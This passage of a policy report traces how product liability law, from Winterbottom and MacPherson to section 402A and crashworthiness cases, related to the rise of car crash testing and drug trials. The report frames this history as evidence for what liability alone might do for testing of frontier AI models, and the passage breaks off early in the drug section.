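# How long liability took to produce systematic safety testing in cars, drugs and consumer products, and what that suggests for AI

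## What does it mean for liability to produce safety testing?

Tort liability is the duty to pay for harm that one wrongfully causes to someone else, which courts enforce through private lawsuits. Product liability is the part that covers harm from defective products. An old argument for both is that they prevent injuries as well as compensate for them, because a company that expects to pay for harm from its products has a reason to look for dangers before selling them.

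History does not fit that argument well. In 1916 New York's highest court held that a car maker could not sell a finished car without testing its parts. Yet short histories usually date crash tests to the regulation of the 1960s, and drug trials to thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects around 1960. Those dates are open to challenge, but whichever dates are right, people could sue the makers of cars, drugs and household goods for decades before testing became standard practice.

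Developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, test new models for dangerous capabilities, partly by choice and partly because of regulation. To know what these voluntary programmes and rules have added, we have to estimate what developers would have done under the threat of lawsuits alone, and older industries supply the nearest evidence. In *Technological Triggers to Tort Revolutions*, the law professor Donald Gifford (2018) argues that nobody can sensibly predict or design liability for AI-controlled machines without knowing how tort law responded to earlier technologies. He examines how machines influenced the law through the number and severity of injuries, the difficulty of proving claims and the usefulness of the technology. This report instead asks how the law influences what companies do before a sale.

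### Negligence, strict liability and defects

Courts use two main standards of liability. *Liability for Accidents*, by the economist Steven Shavell (2005), defines negligence as a standard under which an injurer pays only for harm that results from taking less care than the courts require. Under strict liability, the injurer pays for the harm regardless of how much care they took.

Someone who sues in negligence over an untested product must persuade a court that a reasonable maker would have run a certain test, and that the test would have found the fault. Under strict liability the court need not assess the maker's testing, and the maker decides which tests are worth their cost. Shavell adds that courts cannot observe every kind of care. Under negligence a firm has no reason to spend enough on care that courts cannot see, but under strict liability it does. Searching for dangers that nobody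 has yet noticed is plausibly care of this kind.

Despite its name, strict product liability makes a maker pay for an injury only if the product was defective, as Goldberg and Zipursky stress in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*. Courts distinguish three kinds of defect. A manufacturing defect is a fault in a single unit. A design defect is a danger in the intended design, which every unit shares. A warning defect is a lack of the warnings that would make the product reasonably safe.

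These faults call for different tests. A maker can catch a lemon by inspecting finished units or incoming parts. To find a bad design, someone has to test the design under the conditions users will meet, preferably before production starts. Systematic safety testing means that makers routinely check each new product for foreseeable harms before sale, using planned, repeatable tests. Most of what people now mean by the term, such as crash tests and drug trials, concerns designs and warnings, whereas many of the early lawsuits concerned lemons.

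### From the privity rule to section 402A

For much of the nineteenth century, a person who had not bought a product directly from its maker usually had no claim against the maker. Lawyers trace this privity rule to the Court of Exchequer's *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), an English case about a mail coach. A contractor had agreed with the Postmaster-General to supply the coach and keep it safe. Other contractors provided the horses and hired the driver. In August 1840 the coach broke down from hidden defects, threw the driver and lamed him for life. The judges ruled against the driver because the contractor had promised a safe coach only to the Postmaster-General. Lord Abinger feared that if the driver could sue, so could every passenger and any passer-by whom the coach injured, leading to "an infinity of actions".

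American courts made exceptions, above all for things that endanger life. New Yorkers won damages over a falsely labelled poison, a badly built scaffold and a coffee urn that exploded in a restaurant. In *MacPherson v Buick Motor Co* (1916), Judge Benjamin Cardozo turned these exceptions into a general rule. Donald MacPherson had bought a Buick from a dealer. One wheel had spokes of defective wood, which crumbled, and the car collapsed and threw him out. Buick argued that it owed care only to the dealer, its direct customer. Cardozo replied that the dealer was the one person almost certain not to use the car. Under his rule, a maker owes care to a product's users if the product is likely to injure people when carelessly made and the maker knows that people other than the buyer will use it without testing it again.

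Cardozo also stated a duty to test. Buick had bought the wheel from another company, but it could not market the car "without subjecting the component parts to ordinary and simple tests". The dissenting judge thought this harsh. The supplier had furnished 80,000 wheels, none of which had previously been found to contain bad wood, and Buick had left the strength tests to the supplier. So a leading court did demand product testing in 1916, but the test at issue was a check on the wood in a wheel. Nobody in the case suggested that Buick should have tested the car's design. MacPherson still had to prove carelessness, and the ruling was binding only in New York. In a suit against Cadillac, a federal court had already refused to apply the same principle to cars.

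By 1960 courts generally accepted that car makers owed a duty of care to drivers and their families, but negligence could be hard to prove. In May 1955 Helen Henningsen was driving a ten-day-old Plymouth at about 20 miles an hour when she heard something crack, the steering wheel spun in her hands and the car hit a brick wall. The crash wrecked the front of the car so badly that nobody could tell which part had failed, and the trial judge dismissed the negligence claim. Fine print in the sales contract, using the industry trade association's standard wording, limited the maker's obligations to replacing defective parts for 90 days or 4,000 miles. Justice Francis (1960), writing for the New Jersey Supreme Court in *Henningsen v. Bloomfield Motors, Inc*, struck down this disclaimer and held that the law adds to the sale of a new car a promise, called an implied warranty, that the car is reasonably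 fit to drive. *Sales*, a law review note on the case by Odgers, records that the court also extended the warranty to the buyer's family and to others who used the car with the buyer's consent.

The testing in the Henningsen record is again the inspection of individual cars. Chrysler, which made the Plymouth, sent dealers a list of 66 items to check, tighten or adjust before delivery. The list did not call for dismantling the car or examining all its internal parts.

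Three years later, California's highest court stopped treating a manufacturer's liability as a matter of contract. William Greenman was turning a piece of wood on a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, when the wood flew out and struck him on the forehead. Experts criticized the machine's design, testifying that its set screws were too weak to hold its parts in place under normal vibration and that better fastenings existed. Justice Roger Traynor (1963) upheld a $65,000 verdict in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc*. He wrote that a manufacturer is strictly liable if it sells a product knowing that users will not inspect it for defects, and a defect then injures someone. The court soon applied the rule in a suit against Ford over a car's brakes.

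Traynor had proposed strict liability in 1944, in a separate opinion in a case about Coca-Cola, and it took almost twenty years to become law in one state. Its declared purpose was to make manufacturers bear the cost of injuries that victims are powerless to prevent. *A Model of Products Liability Reform* (Bernstein, 1993) lists safety incentives as one of several promised benefits, along with spreading losses, compensating the injured and easing their burden of proof. The judges who developed this law were not mainly trying to make companies test, so it could achieve much of what they wanted even if testing came late.

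The rule spread through the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that drafts summaries of the law for courts to adopt. Section 402A of its Second Restatement of Torts is usually dated 1965, although the page on the Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* says it was adopted in 1964. The section's text, as given in LSU's *Products Liability*, makes the seller of a defective and unreasonably dangerous product liable for damages even if the seller took "all possible care", and even if the user never dealt with the seller. The vast majority of states have since accepted the section, according to CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook. The Institute's later Restatement, which replaced it, has a separate standard for each kind of defect. Goldberg and Zipursky note that many scholars now find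 the test for defective designs and warnings hard to distinguish from a test of fault. In 1965 it was also unsettled whether a car maker had to design its cars to protect people in a crash.

### When a test pays for the firm

Why might a firm that victims can sue still decline to test? A simple model gives one answer. Let t be the effort that a firm puts into testing, c(t) the cost of that effort, p(t) the chance that the product does harm, D the damages that would cover the harm, and q the chance that a victim sues and wins. More testing raises c and lowers p. The firm chooses t to make this sum as small as possible:

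c(t) + q · p(t) · D

Society bears c(t) + p(t) · D, because the harm is just as large when nobody sues. The firm's sum matches society's only if q equals 1.

Suppose that the expected harm, p times D, is $100 million, that q is 5%, and that a test costing $8 million would halve the expected harm. The test is worth running for society because it prevents $50 million of expected harm. But the firm does not run it, because the test would only reduce the damages it expects to pay from $5 million to $2.5 million.

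The firm would gain from the test only if q rose above 16%. If the law tripled victims' chances of recovering damages, from 5% to 15%, the firm would pay three times as much in damages but still do no more testing. An inspection that cost $1 million and prevented $30 million of the same harm would save the firm $1.5 million in damages even at 5%, so the firm would pay for it. On these assumptions, liability produces simple inspections early and expensive design tests late, if at all.

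Much of the legal history from Winterbottom to section 402A can be read as a series of increases in q. Under the privity rule, q was close to zero for anyone but the direct buyer. MacPherson raised it for drivers who could prove carelessness, and Henningsen and Greenman raised it for people who could not. Time magazine explained in the 1960s that negligence was hard to prove because only the manufacturer knew all the technical facts. Strict liability still did not raise q to 1, since victims could have to dispute the design through expert witnesses. The same article described an eight-week trial over the Chevrolet Corvair in which one racing driver testified that the car was unsafe and another that it was safe.

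The model is a variant of one in Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which also allows for firms that cannot pay in full. In Shavell's model, a firm found liable pays the smaller of the harm and its assets. Suppose a firm worth $100 million has a one-in-ten chance of causing $1 billion in harm, so the expected harm is again $100 million. Even if every victim sues and wins, the firm expects to lose only $10 million. Halving the risk saves it $5 million, which is again less than the $8 million test costs. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. Shavell notes that large firms can be judgment-proof too, and that q tends to be low where victims cannot trace a harm to its source or where the harm is spread thinly over many people, as with many risks to health and the environment.

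The formula also assumes that the firm knows how large the danger is, which it may not. A company that underestimates the danger will take too little care even if q is 1, and testing is often the only way to find out. Hemel (2016), in *Tort Law as a Public Good*, extends the point to whole industries. A firm must spend money to find out whether a precaution is worth its cost, but its rivals can then use the answer too, so each firm may wait for another to pay.

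### Four stages of testing

A claim that an industry "began testing" in some year can refer to any of four events, which histories often merge:

- a first test, in which a company, an inventor or a university shows that someone can measure the hazard at all;
- routine tests inside firms, where every new product goes through a planned set of trials before sale, whether or not outsiders see the results;
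- published comparative tests, in which an outside body puts rival products through the same trial and prints the scores;
- a testing mandate, meaning a law or regulation that requires specified tests or proof of safety.

They need not arrive in this order. Liability bears most directly on routine tests inside firms, because a company can avoid damages by fixing a fault without telling anyone. Liability gives companies little reason to publish their results, since a bad score can help the next plaintiff, and Polinsky and Shavell (2012) observe that duties to disclose risks can weaken the incentive to look for them. Legislators or regulators impose mandates, and lawsuits can influence those decisions only indirectly, for instance by bringing a danger to public attention.

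The lag, meaning the time from a stated starting event to systematic testing or a mandate for it, depends on both the starting event and the stage chosen. For cars, one could count from MacPherson in 1916, which let users in New York sue manufacturers for negligence, or from Greenman in 1963, which let users in California sue without proving negligence. That choice changes the lag by 47 years. Greenman is arguably the fairer start for design tests, and MacPherson for the inspection of parts.

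### Other causes of testing

Industries have often faced both liability and regulation, which makes it hard to say which of them produced a given test. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, names four considerations in choosing between the two: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they are likely to escape suit, and what each system costs to run. A testing mandate binds even a firm that no victim will ever sue. But in Shavell's 1983 model, regulators know less than firms about the dangers of particular products, so the model generally favours using liability and regulation together.

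Buyers can also punish sellers of dangerous products by buying elsewhere. Geistfeld (1997), in *Products Liability*, describes how brand names, word of mouth and a minority of well-informed shoppers push sellers towards safety, but doubts that they push far enough. If a fault doubles the risk of injury from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, customers may need a very long time to notice from experience. Ordinary driving also doesn't show how well a car protects people in a crash. Published comparative tests can give buyers this missing information, and they can begin without a lawsuit.

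Liability insurers could in principle encourage testing by charging careful makers less. Geistfeld cites a US government study which found that in the 1970s premiums rarely reflected how risky the policyholder's products were. If the firm's premium were the same whether or not it tested, the insurer would keep the $2.5 million that the test saved in the example, and the firm would still pay the $8 million bill.

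Researchers such as doctors, engineers and university laboratories may also test a product, because they want to know the answer or because a public body pays them to. Their tests can supply the shared knowledge that, on Hemel's argument, no single firm wants to pay for.

Because safety testing has many possible causes, the fact that it came after liability is only weak evidence that liability produced it. The case for liability is stronger where firms began routine tests after a court ruling but before any statute, and where they tested for the harms that victims could sue over and neglected other harms. It is weaker where outsiders ran the first tests, or where firms began testing only once a regulator required it.

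## How did crash testing of cars become routine?

American carmakers were crashing cars on purpose by the 1930s, and Ford built a permanent crash barrier in 1955. Federal standards that called for barrier crashes took effect in 1968, and about ten years later the US government began comparing new models in crash tests. The leading court ruling that carmakers must design cars with collisions in mind also dates from 1968. Such rulings therefore cannot explain the early tests, unless carmakers were acting on a duty that courts had not yet recognised.

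### Early crashes and the study of injuries

General Motors (GM) opened its proving ground at Milford, Michigan, in 1924. The News Wheel's *How Did Car Safety Crash Tests Originate?* dates the first barrier test there, a deliberate crash into an obstacle, to 1934. GM's *20 facts about Milford Proving Ground, GM's century-old test site* (2024) gives the same year for the first rollover tests but does not mention the barrier test. The 1930s are plausible for both, since Wilson's *State-of-the-Art-A Review of Vehicle Impact Testing* (1970) put the start of impact testing more than 30 years earlier.

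According to Wilson, crash testing used to mean running cars into things and looking at the after-effects. This could show whether a roof caved in, but not whether the occupants would have lived, because in the 1930s nobody knew how much force a human body could withstand.

People outside the car industry supplied most of that knowledge. *Safety Sells* (Albaum, 2005), a history of the airbag, traces their work. Albaum had been an officer of a car insurer that campaigned for airbags, and does not claim to be neutral. Hugh DeHaven had survived a plane crash in the First World War and wanted to know how. In 1942 he published a study of people who had survived falls from heights of 50 to 150 feet. He concluded that the body can briefly withstand 200 times the force of gravity if the force acts across it rather than along it, so better structures could save lives in aircraft and cars. The paper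 led to a wartime project on crash injuries at Cornell's medical school, which DeHaven in effect ran and which continued after the war with private money. John Stapp, an Air Force medical researcher, studied the same limits by subjecting animals and human volunteers, including himself, to very abrupt stops.

Cornell also helped the Indiana State Police record what had hurt people in crashes. A 1952 report on the data linked most fatal rural crashes to ejection from the car. Doors, steering assemblies and windshields caused most of the deaths among people who stayed inside. That same year, DeHaven told the Society of Automotive Engineers that motorists travelled like fragile goods loose in a box.

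In 1954 the first report of Cornell's Automobile Crash Injury Research programme linked deaths to people being thrown through doors that had sprung open. Carmakers then began to fit safety latches, and Ford had them on its 1956 models. No federal law required the latches, and a victim would have struggled to win damages for the lack of one, so carmakers acted mainly because of the research. The latch was perhaps an easy case, because a door that flies open looks like an ordinary fault and fixing it did not change how the car looked or drove.

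The Cornell programme also eased Hemel's problem of who pays for shared knowledge. The Public Health Service and the Army helped fund it, Ford and Chrysler were also contributing money by 1955, and GM followed in 1957.

### Ford's barrier and an insurer's cars

Ford's safety specialists began work on steering columns, seat belts and softer instrument panels in 1953. Ford's *Crash Barrier Building Facts* (2014) dates the company's first crash test, an outdoor collision between two cars, to 1954, and its first barrier to 1955. Management then made safety the theme of its marketing for the 1956 models, which had the new door latches and a deep-dish steering wheel. The wheel substituted for an energy-absorbing column that the engineers had not yet mastered. Buyers could pay extra for seat belts and padding. DeHaven, Stapp and other pioneers attended a Ford Safety Forum, and Cornell let the company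 quote its material on television.

Ford's survey found that 60% of the public had heard and understood its safety message, and demand for seat belts far exceeded the company's plans. But Chevrolet, GM's main brand, far outsold Ford early in the model year, and Ford quietly switched to other themes. Some Ford executives thought sales would have been even lower without the campaign, and one year's figures could not settle the question. Many people in the industry still concluded that safety does not sell, and that belief discouraged carmakers from competing on crash protection.

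In 1951 Liberty Mutual, an insurance company, began a project to design cars in which people could survive a crash at 40 to 50 miles an hour. Its chief engineer, Frank Crandell, led the work, and by 1961 the company had turned standard production cars into two prototypes, Survival Cars I and II. A car insurer has a direct interest in safer designs because it pays for crash injuries even when nobody can sue the car's maker. But insurers don't make cars, and the carmakers ignored or derided the prototypes. Car insurers then stayed out of car design for about a decade.

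Ford kept using its crash barrier after the 1956 campaign. By 1964, when it rebuilt the barrier to a Society of Automotive Engineers standard, it had reached its 170th test, an average of about 17 a year. It ran its 10,000th test in 1995, so the average after 1964 was more than 300 a year. Ford therefore tested regularly from 1955, but 17 tests a year allowed only one or two for each line of cars, so its testing probably did not become systematic until federal standards arrived.

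GM was building up its laboratories in the same years. *The Evolution of Vehicle Safety and Crashworthiness*, by Stack, a GM employee, describes a crash sled that the company designed in 1960 for Wayne State University in Detroit. Cadaver experiments there in 1963 showed that the body could tolerate a load of 340 kilograms on a small area, or 950 kilograms if spread by the steering wheel and its hub. Engineers used the figures to decide how padding should behave. *Crash Research for Vehicle Safety* (1964) reports that GM had used a second sled at Milford since late 1962 to test everything from single door locks to whole cars with dummies aboard, with results comparable to those of the "classical barrier impact test". The sled pushed a car forward sharply instead of stopping it against a wall, which put similar forces on the dummies.

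The two largest American carmakers had crash laboratories before any federal safety standard existed and before courts accepted a duty to design for collisions. But they had no obligation to test every model or to act on the results. Kenneth Stonex, a GM safety engineer, wrote in 1961 that the industry's earlier engineers had worked on preventing accidents but had not applied the other half of industrial safety practice, protecting people when an accident happens anyway.

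### How Congress came to act

Doctors asked for regulation before the public did. In 1955 the American College of Surgeons urged carmakers to provide seats and doors that would stay in place in a crash, and the American Medical Association called for a national body to approve and regulate car construction. In 1956 Representative Kenneth Roberts of Alabama held House hearings on traffic safety that brought together the medical evidence, but the press hardly noticed them.

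Roberts made more headway by focusing on the cars that the government bought. In three successive sessions from 1959, the House passed a bill ordering the General Services Administration to specify safety features for those cars. The bill got out of committee in the Senate in 1964 because Senator Warren Magnuson wanted Roberts's help with a bill on medical care for commercial fishermen. President Johnson signed the car safety bill in August, and Roberts lost his seat that autumn. In June 1965 the agency listed 17 safety devices that federal cars would need from the 1967 model year.

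State laws were also forcing changes. After New York passed a law on seat belts, the major carmakers announced in 1961 that all 1962 models would have anchorages for belts, though not the belts themselves. They made front lap belts standard from January 1964. The carmakers built the same cars for the whole country, so the prospect of differing state rules made a single federal rule easier for them to accept.

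Road deaths rose from 38,000 in 1961 to 53,000 in 1966. In 1965 Senator Abraham Ribicoff of Connecticut opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety. Senator Robert Kennedy asked GM's chairman and president, on national television, how much the company had spent on safety research the year before. They first answered $1.2 million, against profits of $1.7 billion. GM later said the correct figure was $193 million. The gap is so large that the two figures almost certainly measured different things.

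Ralph Nader, a young lawyer who had been writing about car design, helped Ribicoff's staff plan the hearings. Late in 1965 he published *Unsafe at Any Speed*. The book opened with an attack on GM's Corvair, but its chapter on injuries drew on the work of DeHaven, Stapp and the Cornell group. They had distinguished the crash itself from the "second collision", in which the occupants strike the inside of the car. If most injuries happen in the second collision, the car's design matters even when a careless driver caused the crash.

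In March 1966 President Johnson proposed a safety law that would let the government set standards only if it found, after two years, that existing ones were inadequate. Senators Magnuson and Ribicoff wanted standards at once. The carmakers offered to write voluntary standards under an exemption from antitrust law, but in the spring they stopped resisting a federal law and sent a lawyer to negotiate the details. In a Gallup poll that April, 67% of people said the federal government should set safety standards for cars, alone or together with the industry, although the question gave no option for opposing standards altogether. Both houses passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and Johnson signed it on 9 September.

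The Act required the government to issue safety standards for new cars. The standards had to be practicable and objective, and had to specify how well a car must perform rather than how to build it. One reason the Senate committee gave in its report was that buyers could not judge the comparative safety of competing models, which echoes Geistfeld's doubts about consumers. The committee also said that the industry put so little into safety engineering because it believed safety does not sell.

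### What the Corvair lawsuits contributed

Lawsuits became part of this history with the Corvair, a small rear-engined Chevrolet. Plaintiffs claimed that the rear suspension of the early models could make the car veer out of control. Nader's *Automobile Design* (1965), an article for lawyers, reported more than a hundred suits. Philo's *Automobile Products Liability Litigation* (1965) reported 160 or more major suits by June of that year. GM settled the first suit for $70,000 in June 1964, after three days of trial, and won the first jury verdict in August 1965. Time's *Torts* reports that the plaintiff's lawyer in that trial called 46 expert witnesses. After 43 days in court, the jury attributed the accident to an inexperienced driver.

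The Corvair suits gave Nader the opening example for his book, but their larger political effect was accidental. GM hired private detectives to find out whether Nader had a financial stake in the suits, and the detectives also looked into his private life, politics and attitude towards Jews. When the news broke in 1966, GM's president had to apologise to Nader before Ribicoff's subcommittee, and the affair weakened the carmakers' case against the bill.

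So the lawsuits contributed to the Act even though no court had made GM pay for the Corvair's design, but they were probably not essential. Roberts's purchasing law, the Ribicoff hearings and Johnson's message to Congress all came before the scandal, and Albaum traces the movement for federal standards to medical and engineering research. The scandal may have affected how strong the law was more than whether Congress passed one.

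The suits may also have changed the car. GM gave the 1965 Corvair a new rear suspension, and Nader speculated that the litigation had played a role, since the company had known about the better design for years. Philo, a lawyer for injured people, cites a quicker redesign. GM faced more than 150 claims within two years of launching the 1961 Pontiac Tempest, because a beam under the car's front end could catch on railway tracks and manhole covers. GM soon redesigned the car. In both cases plaintiffs alleged a fault that caused accidents, and courts were already willing to hold carmakers liable for that kind of harm.

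The Corvair may not have deserved its reputation. In September 1970 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began reviewing how the 1960–63 cars handled. It concluded in 1972 that they were no more likely to roll over or go out of control than comparable cars of their time.

### Why design suits were rare

By 1965 Nader thought that the law already allowed many more design suits than lawyers were bringing. Lawyers had long assumed that the driver was to blame for both the accident and the injury, and the evidence for a design suit was hard to gather. A suit needed one investigation at the scene and another into engineering decisions that the company had made years before, and few lawyers knew where to find the engineering data or how to question a carmaker's staff. Often the wreck had gone to the junkyard before anyone thought to examine it. In the previous section's model,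 q, the chance that a victim sues and wins, was very low for injuries from the second collision.

Philo adds some legal obstacles, including the defence that the victim had also been careless and many judges' reluctance to let juries hear design claims. One older line of cases did favour victims. In 1939 a Michigan court held the Hudson company to its advertisement for a "seamless steel roof" after a driver cut his head on the roof's welded seam when the car overturned. A carmaker that promised protection in a crash therefore took on a legal risk that competitors avoided by making no such promise.

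Nader describes a South Carolina case that shows how evidence could improve a plaintiff's chances. A 17-year-old girl was riding in a 1949 Ford when it collided with another car at 20 to 25 miles an hour. The crash threw her against the gear lever, which pierced her back and left her paralysed. Her lawyers showed the jury the lever's flimsy plastic knob and pointed out that Ford had used a much thicker one in 1951. John Moore, a former director of the Cornell project, testified for her, and the jury found against Ford. In this case crash research made liability possible, rather than liability leading to the research.

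Nader expected such suits to deter carmakers, who would want to avoid unbudgeted costs, bad publicity and the attention of would-be regulators. His example was the pointed tail fin, which had impaled a number of pedestrians since 1957. He believed carmakers would have dropped it much sooner if courts had made them pay damages.

### Evans and Larsen

Appeal judges were less receptive than the South Carolina jury. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a man had died when another car hit the side of his 1961 Chevrolet station wagon. The suit alleged that GM had been negligent in designing and testing the car, whose X-shaped frame had no side rails. *Automobile "Crashworthiness"* (Hoenig and Werber, 1971) quotes GM's reply that a carmaker did not have to "design or test the design" of a car for the battering it might get from outside forces.

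The Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, agreed by a divided vote. It reasoned that a car's intended purpose does not include collisions, even if its maker can foresee them. The judges noted that GM could also foresee some drivers ending up in water, yet nobody expected it to fit pontoons. They left it to legislators to decide whether cars had to be safe in a collision. Under the ruling, which came in the same year that Congress passed the Safety Act, GM owed its customers no duty to design a car for a crash, and so presumably no duty to crash-test one.

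Two years later, the Eighth Circuit ruled the opposite way. Erling Larsen was driving a 1963 Corvair in Michigan in February 1964 when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. He claimed that the car's steering shaft moved much further back on impact than the shafts in cars designed to prevent this, not that the car had caused the accident. GM answered that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safe or safer to occupy during a collision, and the trial judge agreed.

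In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), Judge Floyd Gibson rejected that view of what a car is for. Some cars on public roads will inevitably collide, and he cited an estimate that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time in an accident that injures or kills someone. Since carmakers know this, Gibson held, they must take reasonable care in design to avoid exposing people to unreasonable risks in a collision. They need not build an accident-proof car, and they pay only for the part of the injury that a better design would have prevented.

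GM had also argued that only legislators should set such standards, and by 1968 Congress had given a federal agency the power to do so. The court read the Safety Act as adding to the law of negligence rather than replacing it. Under the Act, meeting a federal standard does not exempt a company from common-law liability. A carmaker could therefore pass every required test and still lose a lawsuit, which gave it a reason to test for dangers that the standards missed.

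This incentive took years to build up, because many courts preferred Evans. Mississippi's supreme court wrote in 1969 that the great weight of authority was against suits like Larsen's. A Wisconsin judge thought that anyone who bought a Volkswagen must have known the danger of a head-on collision with a heavier vehicle. Hoenig and Werber, who wrote to oppose the new duty, collected more than a dozen such decisions. But the Seventh Circuit abandoned Evans in 1977, and by about 1980 "crashworthiness" had become the usual word for how well a car protects its occupants in a crash, whatever caused it. *Resolution of "Crashworthiness" Design Claims* (Hoenig, 1981) reports that single judgments could by then exceed $2.5 million.

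Crashworthiness suits thus became a serious expense for carmakers only in the 1970s, when federal standards were already in force, so the suits cannot have produced the Act or the first crash laboratories. Carmakers in the 1950s might have seen such suits coming, since a 1956 article in the *Harvard Law Review* argued for liability over unsafe car design. But in 1968 GM was still denying that it had a duty to make cars crashworthy, so it evidently thought it could still win on that question.

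### Standards and the problem of the dummy

William Haddon, a public health doctor who had applied epidemiology to car crashes, became the first head of the new federal agency, later named NHTSA. The Act gave him until 31 January 1967 to issue a first set of standards, based largely on the list for government cars. Nader complained that they reflected what the manufacturers wanted. Haddon replied that he had gone as far as existing knowledge allowed.

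Most of these standards took effect on 1 January 1968, and few of them required a crash test. Many specified tests of single parts, such as the load a door latch or seat had to withstand. Two called for a crash into a barrier at 30 miles an hour. Standard 204 limited how far the steering column could move back towards the driver, which was the danger in Larsen's case, and Standard 301 limited how much fuel could leak. The fuel standard did not cover rear-end crashes until the late 1970s, a gap that became notorious because of the Ford Pinto. Carmakers certified their own cars, and the government checked some that it bought after they went on sale.

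Even these modest rules seem to have saved many lives. In *Evolution of Vehicle Crashworthiness*, NHTSA researchers Hollowell and Hackney credit improved steering assemblies with saving about 22,000 lives between 1968 and 1990. The rules were not responsible for all the lives saved, since GM had introduced its energy-absorbing steering column in 1967, before the standard took effect.

Neither barrier test measured what happened to a person. Standard 208, on protecting occupants, at first only required seat belts, because Haddon's agency lacked the research to specify how much force a body should have to bear. GM used its own crash tests to fight part of that standard. In August 1967 it showed officials films in which unbelted passengers flew forward from the back seat and hit the heads of people held in place by shoulder belts in front. Volvo, which had fitted shoulder belts since 1959, supplied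 a study of 28,000 Swedish crashes. No one wearing Volvo's belts had died at less than 60 miles an hour, while some people without belts had died at speeds as low as 12.

Only about a fifth of American motorists wore their lap belts. Haddon wanted "passive" protection, which works without any action by the user, and the leading candidate was the airbag. The inventor John Hetrick had applied for a patent on one in 1952. Ford was working on the idea by 1957 but lacked a trigger and a gas that could fill the bag in the 40 milliseconds before the occupant hit the inside of the car. A supplier, Eaton, Yale and Towne, took up the idea around 1964. By January 1968, engineers from Eaton and Ford had run 42 sled tests and one barrier crash, and they reported that the airbag offered better survival prospects than any other restraint.

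In 1969 the government proposed to require passive restraints, and in 1970 it adopted a rule that would require carmakers to crash each type of car into a barrier with dummies in the seats and keep the forces on the dummies below set limits. Chrysler and other companies challenged the rule in court. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972) the Sixth Circuit accepted that the agency could demand technology that was not yet ready for sale. But the Act required objective standards, and the official description of the dummy was too loose to meet that requirement. It did not specify, for instance, how flexible the neck should be. Two dummies that fit the description could give different readings in identical crashes, so a car might pass with one and fail with the other.

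Wilson had pointed to the same weakness two years earlier. Engineers knew how to stage and record a crash, but knew less about what kind of body to put in the car and how to infer injuries from the readings. The court suspended the requirement until the agency had specified a better dummy. In 1973 the agency specified one that GM had developed.

The remaining delay was mostly political. For the 1974 models, carmakers fitted a device that stopped the engine from starting until people in the front seats had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, Congress banned it in 1974, and the agency became wary of forcing restraints on the public. In 1976 the transportation secretary, William Coleman, chose a voluntary trial of airbags over a mandate. His successor, Brock Adams, ordered passive restraints in 1977, starting with the 1982 models. The Reagan administration cancelled that order in 1981.

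State Farm, a large car insurer, sued over the cancellation, and in 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that the government had not justified it. By then insurers had taken up car safety again, because they had come to see safer cars as a way to slow the rise in premiums. In 1984 Elizabeth Dole, then the transportation secretary, reinstated the requirement, with a provision that would cancel it if enough states made people wear seat belts. Carmakers began to meet the requirement in their 1987 models, and all new cars had to meet it from September 1989.

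Carmakers thus had no legal obligation to show what a crash would do to a dummy until about 20 years after the Safety Act. The first safety standards took less than two years because they drew on existing knowledge and an existing list. The passive-restraint rule took longer because it needed new science and faced well-organised opponents. In the meantime, customers could not force carmakers to fit passive restraints. GM had offered airbags as an option in 1974, but only a few models had passive restraints before 1987. In the early 1990s, once people had seen airbags work, driver airbags helped sell cars.

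### Crash ratings

The government began publishing crash results before it could require cars to pass a crash test. In 1978 NHTSA started the New Car Assessment Program, which crashes new models into a barrier at 35 miles an hour and publishes the readings from the dummies. That is five miles an hour faster than the test in Standard 208, which adds about a third to the energy of the crash and makes differences between models easier to see. The Autopian's *I Bet You Don't Know the What the First Car Crash Tested* identifies the first car tested in the program as a small 1979 Plymouth Champ.

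The early results were poor even for companies that advertised their cars' safety. NHTSA summarises the forces on a dummy's head in a single number, the head injury criterion, and Standard 208 set the limit at 1,000. A 1979 Volvo scored 1,782 for the driver, because its seat belts let out too much slack and the dummy's head hit the steering assembly. Volvo changed the design, and its 1982 model scored 550. Across all the cars tested, the average score fell from almost 1,300 in 1980 to less than 1,000 in 1992. Fewer than a quarter of the 1979 cars would have met the limits in Standard 208, compared with more than 60% of the 1992 cars.

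Hollowell and Hackney, who worked for the agency that ran the programme, credit it with much of this improvement. Some of the later gains must come from the passive-restraint rule, which took effect over the same period, and from growing fear of crashworthiness lawsuits. The Volvo case is clearer evidence, since the company redesigned a specific part between two published tests, years before the rule applied. Ratings could prompt such changes because they gave buyers the information that the Senate committee had found missing in 1966.

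Insurers added their own ratings in 1995. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which car insurers fund and which Haddon had led after he left the government, began crashing cars at 40 miles an hour with only 40% of the front striking the barrier. This offset crash concentrates the force on one side and can crush the space around the driver even in a car that does well when its whole front hits a wall. In 2012 the institute added a harsher test in which only a quarter of the front strikes a rigid barrier. No federal standard required that test, but by 2014 Ford listed it among its regular tests.

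## How did drug trials become compulsory?

American drug makers have had to show that new products are safe since 1938, thirty years before carmakers had to crash cars into barriers. Thalidomide helped to pass a second testing mandate in 1962, which also required companies to prove in controlled trials that a drug works. These trials usually compare patients who take a drug with similar patients who do not. Drug sellers had also been exposed for much longer than carmakers to lawsuits from people who had not bought from them directly. In New York, a patient could sue the distant seller of a mislabelled poison as early as 1852, 86 years before the first mandate.

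### The wrong extract

Mary Ann Thomas's doctor prescribed her extract of dandelion, a harmless medicine. Her husband bought some from a druggist in Cazenovia, in upstate New York, but the jar contained belladonna, a deadly poison. She had spasms, became confused and briefly seemed likely to die, but she recovered. The druggist had bought the jar from a dealer in New York City, who had bought it from a man named Winchester. Winchester made some plant extracts and bought others, including this one, and sold them all under the label "prepared by A. Gilbert".

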